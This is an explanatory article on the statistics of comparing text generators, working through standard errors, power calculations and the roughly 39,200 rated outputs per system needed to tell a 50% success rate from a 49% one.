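# Telling a 50% Success Rate from a 49% One: How Many Rated Outputs a Comparison of Text Generators Needs

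## What do success rates of 50% and 49% mean, and why do measured rates vary?

A text generator, such as a language model that answers questions, a translation system or a chatbot, produces a text for an input. To compare two generators, evaluators often have people or a program judge each output adequate or inadequate, then check which generator has the larger share of adequate outputs. Suppose one generator succeeds on 50% of its inputs and another on 49%. This example comes from *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (2022), in which von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues wanted to find out how many ratings it takes to tell such close systems apart.

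Success rates are easier to interpret than many other scores for generated text. Over a long run of inputs, a generator with a 50% success rate produces one more adequate output per hundred than a generator with a 49% rate. By contrast, if one translation system scores 0.34 on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with reference translations, and another scores 0.32, it is hard to say what the second system does worse, or whether it does anything worse.

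A text generator's success rate is the probability that an ideal rater gives its output a 1. This rater, which von Däniken and colleagues call an "oracle", takes an input and an output and returns 1 if the output is adequate for that input and 0 if it is not. The inputs and outputs come from two sets, either of which may be infinite. For machine translation, these are all the sentences of the source language and all the sentences of the target language; for a chatbot, they are all dialogue contexts and all responses.

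In practice, human raters or software stand in for the oracle, and their mistakes are a separate problem. The success rate also depends on what counts as adequate. In their applications, von Däniken and colleagues counted a translation as adequate only if expert annotators found no mistake in it, and a chatbot's response only if every annotator took it for a human's. A less strict rule would have raised the rates. So comparing 50% with 49% is fair only if both generators get the same kind of input and are judged by the same rule.

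Real generators are more likely to succeed on easy questions than on hard ones, so the definition needs to average over inputs. The success rate is then the probability of an adequate output for an input drawn at random from the intended population, such as all the questions that customers will ask a chatbot next year. A generator can have a 50% success rate by succeeding half the time on every input, or by always succeeding on half of the inputs and never on the rest.

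Evaluators cannot observe a system's success rate directly, so they estimate it by collecting an output for each of n inputs and dividing the number of adequate outputs by n. The result is the measured rate. Von Däniken and colleagues measured rates of 67%, 64% and 58% for three translation systems, using 527 expert-rated outputs per system. Another 527 sentences would have given somewhat different rates for the same systems.

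### Sampling variance

For counting successes, each output of a generator with a 50% success rate is like a coin flip. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 flips of real coins. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, and the analysis found moderate evidence that the coins did not differ in their chance of heads. Yet five coins flipped 1,000 times each landed heads 484, 498, 505, 506 and 518 times. Chance is enough to explain the 3.4-point gap between the highest rate, from a Swiss 20-centime piece, and the lowest, from a silver German 20-mark piece.

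This scatter is sampling variance, and its size follows from a short calculation. Write p for the success rate and score each output 1 or 0. A score of 1 lies 1 − p above the average and turns up with probability p; a score of 0 lies p below the average and turns up with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance, which is the variance of a single score, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², and that simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error of the measured rate:

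SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

At p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.6 points, or about 16 heads, so 484 and 518 heads are both unremarkable. It is practically the same at p = 0.49. The standard error is largest at a success rate of 50%, and at 90% it is only 0.9 points for 1,000 outputs.

For large n, measured rates follow a bell curve around the success rate, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The usual 95% interval is therefore the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 × SE, with the measured rate also replacing the unknown p in the calculation of SE. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to textbook statistics for evaluators of language models, Miller (2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every score. Near 50%, the interval is about ±9.8 points for 100 outputs, ±3.1 for 1,000 and ±1.0 for 10,000. Bartoš and colleagues report intervals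 of similar widths for coin flips: 37.9% to 58.2% for a Canadian quarter with 48 heads in 100 flips, 45.3% to 51.5% for the German coin with 1,000 flips, and 48.2% to 50.3% for a ten-cent euro piece with 9,165 flips. Because SE shrinks with the square root of the number of outputs, an interval one-tenth as wide needs 100 times as many outputs.

The "95%" describes the procedure. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that if one repeated the sampling many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. People commonly misread this as a 95% probability that the particular interval they calculated contains it. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions and true rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, nominal 95% intervals based on the bell curve contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. This method also gives an interval of zero width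 to a model that gets everything right. The bell curve approximation is good enough near 50% with several hundred outputs or more.

Coin tosses have a bias about as small as the gap between 50% and 49%. A physical model of coin tossing predicts that a coin lands on the side it started from about 51% of the time. Two earlier experimenters each flipped a coin 20,000 times, which gives each rate a margin of error of about ±0.7 points. One got 51.2% and the other 50.1%, and the published verdict was "ambiguous". With almost nine times as many flips as those two combined, Bartoš and colleagues estimated the rate at 50.8%, with an interval from 50.6% to 50.9%. They also found that the bias differs from person to person, so chance may not fully explain the earlier disagreement.

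### The gap between two measured rates

Comparing two generators means estimating the gap between their success rates, and that gap is noisier than either rate. When the two samples are independent, the variance of the gap is the sum of the variances of the two rates. The variances add even though the rates are subtracted, because an error in the second rate is as likely to push the gap up as down, so on average it doesn't cancel the error in the first. For example, if one rate comes out two points too high and the other two points too low, the gap is off by four points.

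For 1,000 outputs per generator, the variances of the two measured rates add up to 0.25/1,000 + 0.2499/1,000, or about 0.0005. The square root of that sum is the standard error of the gap, 2.2 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of ±4.4 points. With a true gap of one point, about 95% of such evaluations would show a measured gap between −3.4 and +5.4 points.

| Rated outputs per generator | Standard error of one rate | 95% interval on one rate | 95% interval on the gap |
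|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 points | ±13.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±3.1 points | ±4.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ±1.0 points | ±1.4 points |

These calculations assume independent draws, and they can be badly wrong when inputs share a source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) examines this using grade-school mathematics problems, many of them variants of a common template. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over repeated draws when every problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the 100 problems were ten variants from each of ten templates. The ordinary interval had nearly the same width in both designs, and with ten templates it contained the true score about half the time. The 2.7 is below the 5.0 in the table because Qiu averaged 16 attempts per problem and drew from a limited pool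 with a fixed mix of difficulty.

### These inputs, or inputs like them

An evaluator could avoid one source of variation by giving the generator the same 1,000 inputs every time. Whether that helps depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of test questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

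*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A gets 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions right, model B gets 52 right, and neither model ever changes its answers. B is certainly better on these 100 questions. But its lead is very weak evidence that it is better on questions of this kind, because the random selection of questions alone gives the number of correct answers a standard deviation of 5, so chance will routinely produce a difference of more than two.

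Most generators change their answers from run to run, which leaves some uncertainty even about benchmark accuracy. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. An agent's best run beat its worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The variation remained even at a sampling temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimize randomness in the choice of words. One agent averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point from run to run. The formula gives 2.1 points for 500 tasks at that rate. Its figure is larger because it also includes the chance in which 500 tasks were chosen, while the reruns reflect only the chance in the agent's behaviour.

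Miller writes the variance of a score as the sum of these two parts. Suppose the probability of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across inputs. Then the choice of inputs contributes 1/12 and the randomness of the answers 1/6, which add up to 1/4, the value of p(1 − p) for a fair coin. With 1,000 inputs and one answer to each, the margin of error is about ±2.5 points for benchmark accuracy and ±3.1 for generalized accuracy. The whole 1/4 comes from the choice of inputs if a generator always succeeds on half of them and never on the rest, and from the randomness of the answers if it has an even chance on every input. Because the total is the same in each case, the formula still holds when the success rate is defined as an average over easy and hard inputs.

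Whether two models differ significantly can depend on which kind of accuracy is estimated. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of the work, compares models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. It shows wider intervals for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not in general. The simple formula above gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but its intervals for benchmark accuracy are wider than necessary.

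Wang sees few cases in which only the fixed set matters, such as a driving test with published questions or an important open problem like P versus NP. Someone choosing a translation system wants to know how well it will translate next month's documents. Generalizing to new inputs requires an assumption. Miller assumes that the questions are drawn at random from an unseen "super-population", but evaluation sets rarely come about that way, because people collect what they can get. The interval accounts for chance in drawing inputs like the collected ones, but not for the possibility that next month's documents are of another kind. From here on, success rates and true gaps refer to the population unless otherwise stated.

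### False positives and power

An evaluator testing at the 5% level declares a difference when the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero. If the true gap is zero, about 5% of evaluations will still find a difference, which is a false positive.

Power is the probability that the test detects a true gap of a stated size. Evaluators can set the false-positive rate by choosing a threshold, but power depends on that threshold, the size of the gap, and the number of rated outputs. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found that experiments with too little power were widespread in research on language processing.

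## How many rated outputs does it take to tell 50% from 49%?

An evaluator needs about 39,200 rated outputs from each generator, or 78,500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 50% and a 49% success rate. This holds if the ratings are error-free and each generator answers its own independent random sample of inputs. Evaluators usually need fewer outputs if both generators answer the same inputs, and more if the ratings contain mistakes.

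### Where the formula comes from

With n rated outputs per generator, measured gaps follow a bell curve around the true gap, with this standard error:

SE of the gap = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and each term in the square brackets is the variance of a single score from one generator.

An evaluator testing at the 5% level declares a difference when the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. This multiplier, z_false-positive, is larger for stricter tests. For example, it is 2.58 for a false-positive rate of 1%.

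If the true gap were exactly at the threshold, the measured gap would fall below it half the time. For 80% power, the true gap must be large enough that the measured gap falls below the threshold only 20% of the time. The lowest 20% of a bell curve ends 0.84 standard errors below its centre, so the true gap must be z_power = 0.84 standard errors above the threshold.

Together, the true gap has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applies the same bar of 2.80 to the gaps on public leaderboards of language models. Written out, the requirement is

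gap = (z_false-positive + z_power) × √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

and squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = (z_false-positive + z_power)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / gap²

The gap goes in as a proportion, so one point is 0.01.

Small gaps need so many outputs because the gap is squared in the denominator. The gap must equal 2.80 standard errors, so if the gap halves, the standard error has to halve too. The standard error is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many outputs.

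The formula is standard in other fields. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to plan a comparison of pass rates of 50% and 65%, and gets 167 people per group. The calculation is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.0225 ≈ 167.

It is an approximation, but a very good one for this purpose. It leaves out the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, which Kotawala puts at less than one in a thousand when power is 80%. Some textbooks calculate the threshold slightly differently. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018), a guide for heart and chest surgeons, uses the average of the two rates for the threshold, because groups that don't differ share a single rate. For 50% against 49%, this adds three outputs per generator.

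### The one-point gap in full

At success rates of 50% and 49%, the variances of a single score are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.49 × 0.51 = 0.2499, which add up to 0.4999. Dividing that sum by the square of the gap, 0.01² = 0.0001, gives 4,999. The number of rated outputs needed from each generator is 4,999 times a factor that depends on how much power the evaluator wants.

| Power | z_power | (1.96 + z_power)² | Rated outputs per generator |
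|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 3.84 | 19,200 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 7.85 | 39,200 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 10.51 | 52,500 |

With 19,200 outputs per generator, the 95% interval on the gap is ±1 point. That is too wide to detect a true gap of one point reliably, because the measured gap comes out below one point about half the time, and the interval then includes zero.

Much smaller evaluations will probably miss the difference. Hickey and colleagues suggest that researchers who cannot reach the sample size they need should calculate the power of the largest sample they can collect. With 1,000 outputs per generator, an evaluator has a 7% chance of declaring a difference between 50% and 49%, compared with 5% if the two generators were equally good. With 10,000 outputs each, the chance of detecting the difference is still only 29%.

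At two minutes per rating, the 78,500 ratings needed for 80% power would take one person about 2,600 hours, or 65 forty-hour weeks. At 30 seconds each, they would still take about 650 hours. Von Däniken and colleagues worked with 527 expert ratings per translation system, and this comparison needs about 74 times as many per generator.

Different conventions would change the number of outputs needed, but not by an order of magnitude. Naqvi and colleagues trace the 80% power standard to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who treated a false positive as about four times as serious as a missed effect and so accepted a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of a missed effect. Cohen offered this as a reasonable default for behavioural research, and people who compare text generators have no special reason to follow it. Where missing a real effect would have serious consequences, Naqvi and colleagues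 suggest 90% or 95% power, and 95% requires about 65,000 outputs per generator.

An evaluator could also test only whether the first generator is better, ignoring any sign that it is worse. That lowers z_false-positive to 1.645 and the requirement to about 30,900. Naqvi and colleagues want an explicit justification for this choice, which is hard to give when either generator could be better.

Reusing old ratings is a more useful way to reduce the number of new ones needed. Suppose a company has already rated 100,000 outputs of its current chatbot and wants to compare a new one with it. The current chatbot's measured rate then adds little to the standard error, and the new one needs about 24,400 rated outputs for 80% power instead of 39,200. Even if the company knew the current rate exactly, the new chatbot would still need about 19,600. This works only if both sets of ratings cover the same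 kind of input and follow the same rule for what is adequate. Evaluators with no old ratings need close to the fewest ratings in total if they split them equally between the generators.

### Other gaps and other success rates

Larger gaps are far cheaper to detect. These are the requirements for 80% power when the better generator succeeds 50% of the time, with the hours that raters would need for both generators at two minutes per output:

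| True gap | Success rates | Rated outputs per generator | Hours of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 50% and 40% | 385 | 26 |
| 5 points | 50% and 45% | 1,560 | 104 |
| 2 points | 50% and 48% | 9,800 | 650 |
| 1 point | 50% and 49% | 39,200 | 2,600 |
| 0.5 points | 50% and 49.5% | 157,000 | 10,500 |

One person could rate enough outputs to detect a ten-point gap in less than a week, but would need about five years of full-time work to detect a half-point gap. Published tables agree closely with the formula. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, from a psychology research unit in Cambridge, lists 389 per group for 50% against 40%, which differs from the formula's result by four, presumably because of a slightly different approximation.

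For rates near 50%, the variances add up to almost exactly 0.5, and 7.85 × 0.5 is 3.92, so n is roughly 4 divided by the square of the gap. That makes n about 400 for a gap of ten percentage points and 40,000 for a gap of one.

The shortcut also works backwards. With n outputs per generator, the smallest detectable gap is about 2 divided by the square root of n, which is 6.3 points for 1,000 outputs and 2.0 points for 10,000. Miller recommends this calculation for deciding whether an evaluation with a fixed number of questions is worth running.

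A one-point gap takes fewer outputs to detect when the success rates are further from 50%, because scores vary less when most outputs succeed or most fail. Telling 90% from 89% takes about 14,700 outputs per generator, telling 95% from 94% takes about 8,200, and telling 99% from 98% takes about 2,300. Telling 10% from 11% takes exactly as many as telling 90% from 89%.

The two weakest chatbots that von Däniken and colleagues compared had measured rates of 7% and 4%, with about 600 ratings each. The gap was only about two points before rounding, and it fell just short of significance. Near 50%, with the same number of ratings, a measured gap would have had to be about 5.7 points to be significant.

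But a one-point drop matters more when the success rate is high. A generator that drops from 50% to 49% fails 51 times in a hundred instead of 50, which few users would notice. One that drops from 95% to 94% fails a fifth more often, and one that drops from 99% to 98% fails twice as often. A one-point difference is also easier to detect between high rates, partly because it is a larger relative change in failures.

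This causes trouble for evaluators who plan in relative terms, which Naqvi and colleagues list as a common mistake. A developer who hopes to cut failures by a fifth needs 385 outputs per generator if the failure rate would fall from 50% to 40%, but about 6,700 if it would fall from 5% to 4%. So as generators get better, evaluators need more ratings to confirm an improvement of the same relative size.

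### Just significant and reliably detected

Von Däniken and colleagues conclude that evaluators who use only human ratings need at least 5,000 rated outputs per generator to distinguish two systems that are two percentage points apart, whereas the formula gives 9,800 at 80% power. Nearly all of the difference comes from how they define "distinguish".

For human ratings alone, which they treat as error-free, they report a "measurable difference" for each number of ratings, meaning a difference that reaches statistical significance under the given conditions. It is 13.4 points with 100 ratings per generator, 4.3 with 1,000, and 1.9 with 5,000. They calculate it as 1.96 × √(2 × the variance of one measured rate), which is the formula for the gap with z_power left out and equals the half-width of the 95% interval on the gap. Their figures are slightly below those for 50% because they used a success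 rate of 60%, where the variance of a single score is 0.24. For 1,000 ratings, √(2 × 0.24 / 1,000) is 2.19 points, and 1.96 times that is 4.3.

The calculation also assumes that every count equals its expected value, so that a generator with a 60% success rate gets exactly 600 adequate outputs out of 1,000. Von Däniken and colleagues acknowledge that bad luck would move the real counts, and they describe their results as a useful guideline that may not be exact. If the true gap is 4.3 points, which is right at the edge of significance with 1,000 ratings per generator, the measured gap will be smaller than that about half the time, and the evaluator will then find no significant difference. The measurable difference is therefore the gap that an evaluation detects with 50% power.

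If two generators have true success rates of 50% and 48%, their variances add up to 0.4996. With 5,000 ratings per generator, the standard error of the gap is √(0.4996 / 5,000), or 1.00 point. The evaluator declares a difference if the measured gap exceeds 1.96 points. The true gap of 2 points is barely above that, so power is about 52%. For 80% power, the 2-point gap must equal 2.80 standard errors, so the standard error must fall to 0.714 points. That takes 0.4996 / 0.00714², or about 9,800 ratings per generator.

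The same correction applies whatever the gap. Going from 1.96 to 2.80 standard errors multiplies the number of ratings by (2.80 / 1.96)², or 2.04. Alternatively, with the number of ratings unchanged, it multiplies the gap by 1.43:

| Human ratings per generator | Gap that just reaches significance, from von Däniken and colleagues | Smallest detectable gap (80% power) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.4 points | 19.1 points |
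| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 6.1 points |
| 2,500 | 2.7 points | 3.9 points |
| 5,000 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |

With 527 ratings per system, von Däniken and colleagues found a significant difference between two translation systems with measured success rates of 64% and 58%. If those were the true rates, a new evaluation of the same size, with independent samples, would have only about an even chance of finding the difference again. An 80% chance would require about 1,030 ratings per system.

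Low power can also explain why only one of the two early experiments, with 20,000 coin tosses each, found a significant same-side bias. If the true rate in both was the 50.8% that Bartoš and colleagues later estimated, each had a 62% chance of a significant result. Exactly one significant result was the most likely outcome, with a probability of 47%.

Kotawala found a similar borderline case on a public leaderboard. Two language models were 0.46 points apart on HellaSwag, a set of 10,042 questions about how a passage continues. The p-value, the probability of measuring a gap at least this large if the true gap is zero, was 0.049. An exact version of the test gave 0.054, on the other side of the usual 0.05 limit. Because both models answered the same questions, the standard error was smaller than for independent samples, but the relation between significance and power is the same. Kotawala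 calculated that the benchmark had about half the questions needed to detect a true gap of 0.46 points with 80% power.

Kotawala adds that this concerns the size of the benchmark, and does not overturn the significance test or show that the two models are equally good. An evaluator planning a new test set for gaps of that size should make it twice as large.

### When no formula fits

The formula requires independent scores of 0 or 1. Scores in evaluations are often not independent, for example when several inputs come from the same document or when one person rates hundreds of outputs.

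For inputs in groups of equal size, Naqvi and colleagues multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of inputs per group. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how alike the scores within a group are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than scores from different groups and 1 when they are identical. With 20 inputs per group and an ICC of only 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so telling 50% from 49% takes about 76,500 outputs per generator instead of 39,200.

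More complicated designs may have no ready formula, and then evaluators can estimate power by simulation. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* sets out a general procedure, which for the one-point gap would go like this:

1. Assume success rates of 50% and 49% and choose a number of outputs, say 39,200 per generator.
2. Have a computer draw that many random scores for each imaginary generator at its assumed rate.
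3. Run the planned significance test on the simulated scores.
4. Repeat the draw and the test thousands of times, and count how often the result is significant and favours the better generator.

The share of such results is the estimated power, which should be close to 80% in this simple case. This estimate has sampling variance, so its margin is about ±2.5 points with 1,000 repetitions and ±0.8 points with 10,000. If the power is too low, the evaluator increases the number of outputs and runs the simulation again.

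The advantage of simulation is that the second step can include anything the real evaluation will contain, such as raters who differ in strictness, inputs that share a template, or scores on a five-point scale. The third step can use any test, including one that has no known sample-size formula. For all the cases in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, the simulations took only minutes on a laptop. In one case, 65% of people prefer the second of two dialogue systems. A sample of 100 people gives over 80% power to detect this preference, and a sample of 25 gives about 30%.

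Evaluators can run the simulation with sk-power, an open-source Python library that Basile, Sarvazyan and González (2026) introduced in *How Many Samples Do We Need?*. It follows the style of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, so that researchers in the field will find it familiar. Users can simulate an evaluation before they collect any ratings and estimate the smallest gap it would detect. They can also check how reliable a reported improvement is. Basile and colleagues argue that many evaluations in language processing have too little power, which has led researchers to overstate improvements. They want power analysis to become routine in evaluation design.

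A simulation can give the wrong sample size if the evaluator assumes the wrong gap, and a small trial run is a poor guide to the gap. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), a study of whether language models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers, used trial runs of 100 instances per model to project the sample sizes needed for 80% power. It projected about 400 instances for GLM-5.3, which had a gap of 8.8 points in the trial, and more than 5,000 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, which had a gap of 1.6 points.

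But the 95% interval for GLM-5.3's gap ran from −1.5 to 19.1 points. The study would need about 85 instances if the true gap were 19.1 points and about 7,700 if it were 2 points. For a third model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gap in the trial run was 3.8 points, and the projected requirement was about 1,800 instances. In the full run, the gap was 6.0 points, which was barely significant with only 300 instances.

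For this reason, Naqvi and colleagues advise against basing the sample size on the gap seen in a trial run. They recommend basing it on the smallest difference that matters in practice and using the trial run to learn other things, such as how much the scores vary. An evaluator who would switch translation systems for a one-point improvement should plan to detect a one-point gap, whatever the gap in the first hundred outputs.

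## What does a measured lead of one point show?

Suppose an evaluator rates 1,000 outputs from each of two generators and counts 500 adequate outputs from generator A (50%) and 490 from generator B (49%). This lead is only slight evidence that A is better, because equally good generators often differ by this much.

With samples of this size, the standard error of the gap is 2.2 points, so a one-point lead is less than half a standard error. If both generators have true success rates of 50%, their measured rates will still differ by a point or more in about two thirds of evaluations, so a one-point lead is not enough to name a winner.

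If the true gap is one point, the better generator comes out ahead about 67% of the time, and the test has about 7% power. With smaller gaps, the order is closer to chance. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated two models with success rates of 50.5% and 50.0% on 500 tasks, and the worse model won 43.4% of 3,000 evaluations.

### How strongly the lead favours A

A one-point lead provides some evidence, but very little. A result supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of that support.

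A measured lead of one point for A is about 1.5 times as likely if A is better by one point as it is if B is better by one point. In the first case, the result lies at the peak of the bell curve. In the second, it lies two points, or 0.89 standard errors, from the peak, where the curve is 67% as high, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.67 in favour of A. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand should now put the probability that A is better at 60%.

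One such lead is some evidence that A is better. Likelihood ratios from independent evaluations multiply, so ten evaluations that each put A ahead by one point favour A by about 55 to 1, which would be impossible if each lead were no evidence. A single evaluation with 10,000 outputs per generator and the same one-point lead gives the same ratio.

The lead is even weaker evidence that the generators differ at all. A measured lead of one point is only 1.1 times as likely if A is truly one point better as it is if the two are equal.

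To turn a likelihood ratio into the probability that A is better, an evaluator needs a prior, which is the probability assigned to each size of gap before the ratings came in. With a flat prior, which treats all gaps as equally likely, the probability that A is better is 67%.

Bowyer and colleagues describe an easy way to calculate such a probability. They start from a uniform prior on each success rate, combine it with the counts, and draw thousands of plausible success rates for each generator. The probability that A is better is the share of draws in which A's rate is higher. For 500 and 490 adequate outputs, it is again 67%. They prefer uniform priors because choosing a more specific prior can be arbitrary and bias the result.

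But a uniform prior on each rate assumes that the gap is probably large. Two rates drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 100% have only a 2% chance of being within a point of each other, and they differ by 33 points on average, which is far more than anyone expects between two versions of the same chatbot.

Suppose instead that the prior for the gap is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one point, so that the true gap has about a two-in-three chance of being under a point. The best estimate of the gap is then the measured lead multiplied by

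prior variance / (prior variance + SE²) = 1 / (1 + 5) = 0.17

The one-point lead shrinks to 0.17 points, with a standard deviation of 0.91, and the probability that A is better is 57%. The choice of prior matters less as the evaluation grows:

| Rated outputs per generator | Likelihood ratio for "A better by a point" against "B better by a point" | Probability that A is better, flat prior | Probability that A is better, prior expecting small gaps |
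|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.04 to 1 | 56% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 to 1 | 67% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 55 to 1 | 92% | 88% |
| 39,200 | over 6 million to 1 | 99.7% | 99.6% |

All four rows are for a measured lead of exactly one point. Reaching 80% power takes 39,200 outputs per generator, and with that many, a one-point lead is enough under either prior to show which generator is better.

The reasonable prior depends on the generators. Someone who compares systems from unrelated developers might expect gaps of around ten points, which brings the answer for 1,000 outputs back to 67%. Small gaps are more typical when developers compete for the top of a leaderboard. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, Xu and colleagues counted 13 increases in the top score during 2025, with a median of 0.8 points. However, these increases are in measured scores, so they include luck as well as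 improvement.

### Why significant results exaggerate small gaps

With 1,000 outputs per generator, a measured gap near 50% has to exceed 4.4 points to be significant. If the true gap is one point, any significant measured gap will be more than four times as large as the true one, and it may favour the wrong generator.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose that researchers calculate two risks. The Type S (sign) error rate is the probability that a statistically significant estimate has the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

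Imagine 1,000 evaluations of two generators with a true gap of one point, each with 1,000 outputs per generator. About 65 will find that the better generator is significantly ahead, 8 will find that the worse one is, and 927 will find no significant difference. So about one significant result in nine has the wrong sign. As a formula, with Φ for the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard errors, the sign error rate is

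Φ(−1.96 − gap/SE) / power = 0.008 / 0.073 = 0.11

The significant gaps average 5.3 points in size, so the exaggeration ratio is 5.3. Gelman and Carlin estimated this ratio by simulation. Lu, Qiu and Deng later derived an exact expression for it in *A note on Type S/M errors in hypothesis testing*.

*Beyond Power Calculations* also discusses an example with rates close to 50%. Kanazawa (2007) reported that in a survey of 2,972 people, 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The eight-point gap was statistically significant (p = 0.015), with a standard error of 3.3 points. But other research on sex ratios had found effects of around one point, such as a shift from 48.5% to 49.5% girls.

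Gelman and Carlin calculated that if the true gap were one point, a survey like this would have a 4.9% chance of a significant result in the right direction and a 1.1% chance of one in the wrong direction. A significant result would be in the wrong direction 19% of the time and would exaggerate the gap eightfold on average. If the true gap were 0.3 points, a significant result would be in the wrong direction about 40% of the time and would exaggerate the gap about 25-fold on average.

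Significant results from studies with little power are often wrong about the size or direction of the effect. Gelman and Carlin therefore call some researchers' belief that such results are especially impressive a misconception. At 80% power, significant results exaggerate the effect by only 12% on average, and about one in a million has the wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and wrong signs when it is below about 10%.

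These calculations need a plausible true gap from outside the evaluation. If the true gap is one point but an evaluator measures a significant gap of 5.3 points and uses that instead, they will calculate a power of about 66% rather than 7% and conclude that 1,000 outputs were nearly enough. Gelman and Carlin recommend trying a range of plausible effects, drawn from earlier research where possible. They warn that published effects are often too large as well, because they too tend to be selected for significance.

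Lakens and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, would mostly reserve the concepts of sign and size errors for teaching and for discussing studies that broke good research practice. To warn about exaggeration, they prefer the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that would be significant (4.4 points in this example). If a true gap of exactly zero is implausible, they recommend testing whether the gap exceeds some minimum instead of whether it differs from zero.

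Gelman disagreed in a reply to Lakens's blog post *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (2025). Gelman rarely uses the two errors in applied work because they describe what happens when researchers select results for significance, which Gelman seldom does. But Gelman still recommends them to researchers who do select this way, and thinks nearly every study should start with some calculation of this kind.

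The dispute doesn't affect the arithmetic. The critical effect size is simpler because an evaluator can calculate it without guessing the true gap. It is enough to show that 1,000 outputs cannot give an estimate of a one-point gap that is both significant and accurate, but it doesn't measure the risk that a significant result favours the wrong generator.

### Why a non-significant result does not show equality

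A measured lead of one point with 1,000 outputs per generator is far from statistically significant. That result is little evidence that the two generators perform equally well, because the test would miss a true one-point gap 93% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −3.4 to +5.4 points. The ratings fit A being five points better about as well as they fit B being three points better.

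A non-significant lead is still some evidence of which generator is better. When the true gap is one point, the better generator is ahead in about 66% of the evaluations that find no significant difference.

Showing that two generators are practically equal requires a different test. *Beyond “non-significant” results* (2026) recommends equivalence testing with two one-sided tests. The evaluator first chooses the smallest gap that would matter, say one point. One test checks whether the data rule out A being better by a point or more, and the other does the same for B. If the data rule out both, the evaluator can say that the generators differ by less than a point. At the 5% level, this happens when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −1 and +1 points.

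With 1,000 outputs per generator, the 90% interval extends 3.7 points on each side of the measured gap. Even if both generators got exactly 500 adequate outputs, the evaluator could not rule out a gap of three points. If the generators really are equal, the evaluator needs about 42,800 outputs from each to have an 80% chance of showing that their success rates differ by less than one point. That is slightly more than the number needed to detect a one-point gap.

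### What happens when evaluators pick the top scorer

So far, the evaluator has compared two generators chosen in advance. Often the evaluator has more candidates and looks at the one that scored highest. Its measured rate is then, on average, higher than its true rate, even if the ratings are perfect.

If an evaluator rates an independent sample of 1,000 outputs from each of ten generators that all have a 50% success rate, each measured rate is unbiased and has a standard error of 1.6 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest measured rate will average about 52.4%. Choosing the generator with that rate does no harm, since all ten are equally good, but the evaluator should expect it to succeed 50% of the time in use.

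When ten equally good generators are ranked by score, the first leads the second by nearly 0.9 points on average, so a one-point lead is about what chance alone would produce. The highest and lowest scores differ by 4.9 points on average, which is more than the 4.4 needed for significance. In more than half of such evaluations, an ordinary test would find a significant difference between the top and bottom generators even though they are equally good.

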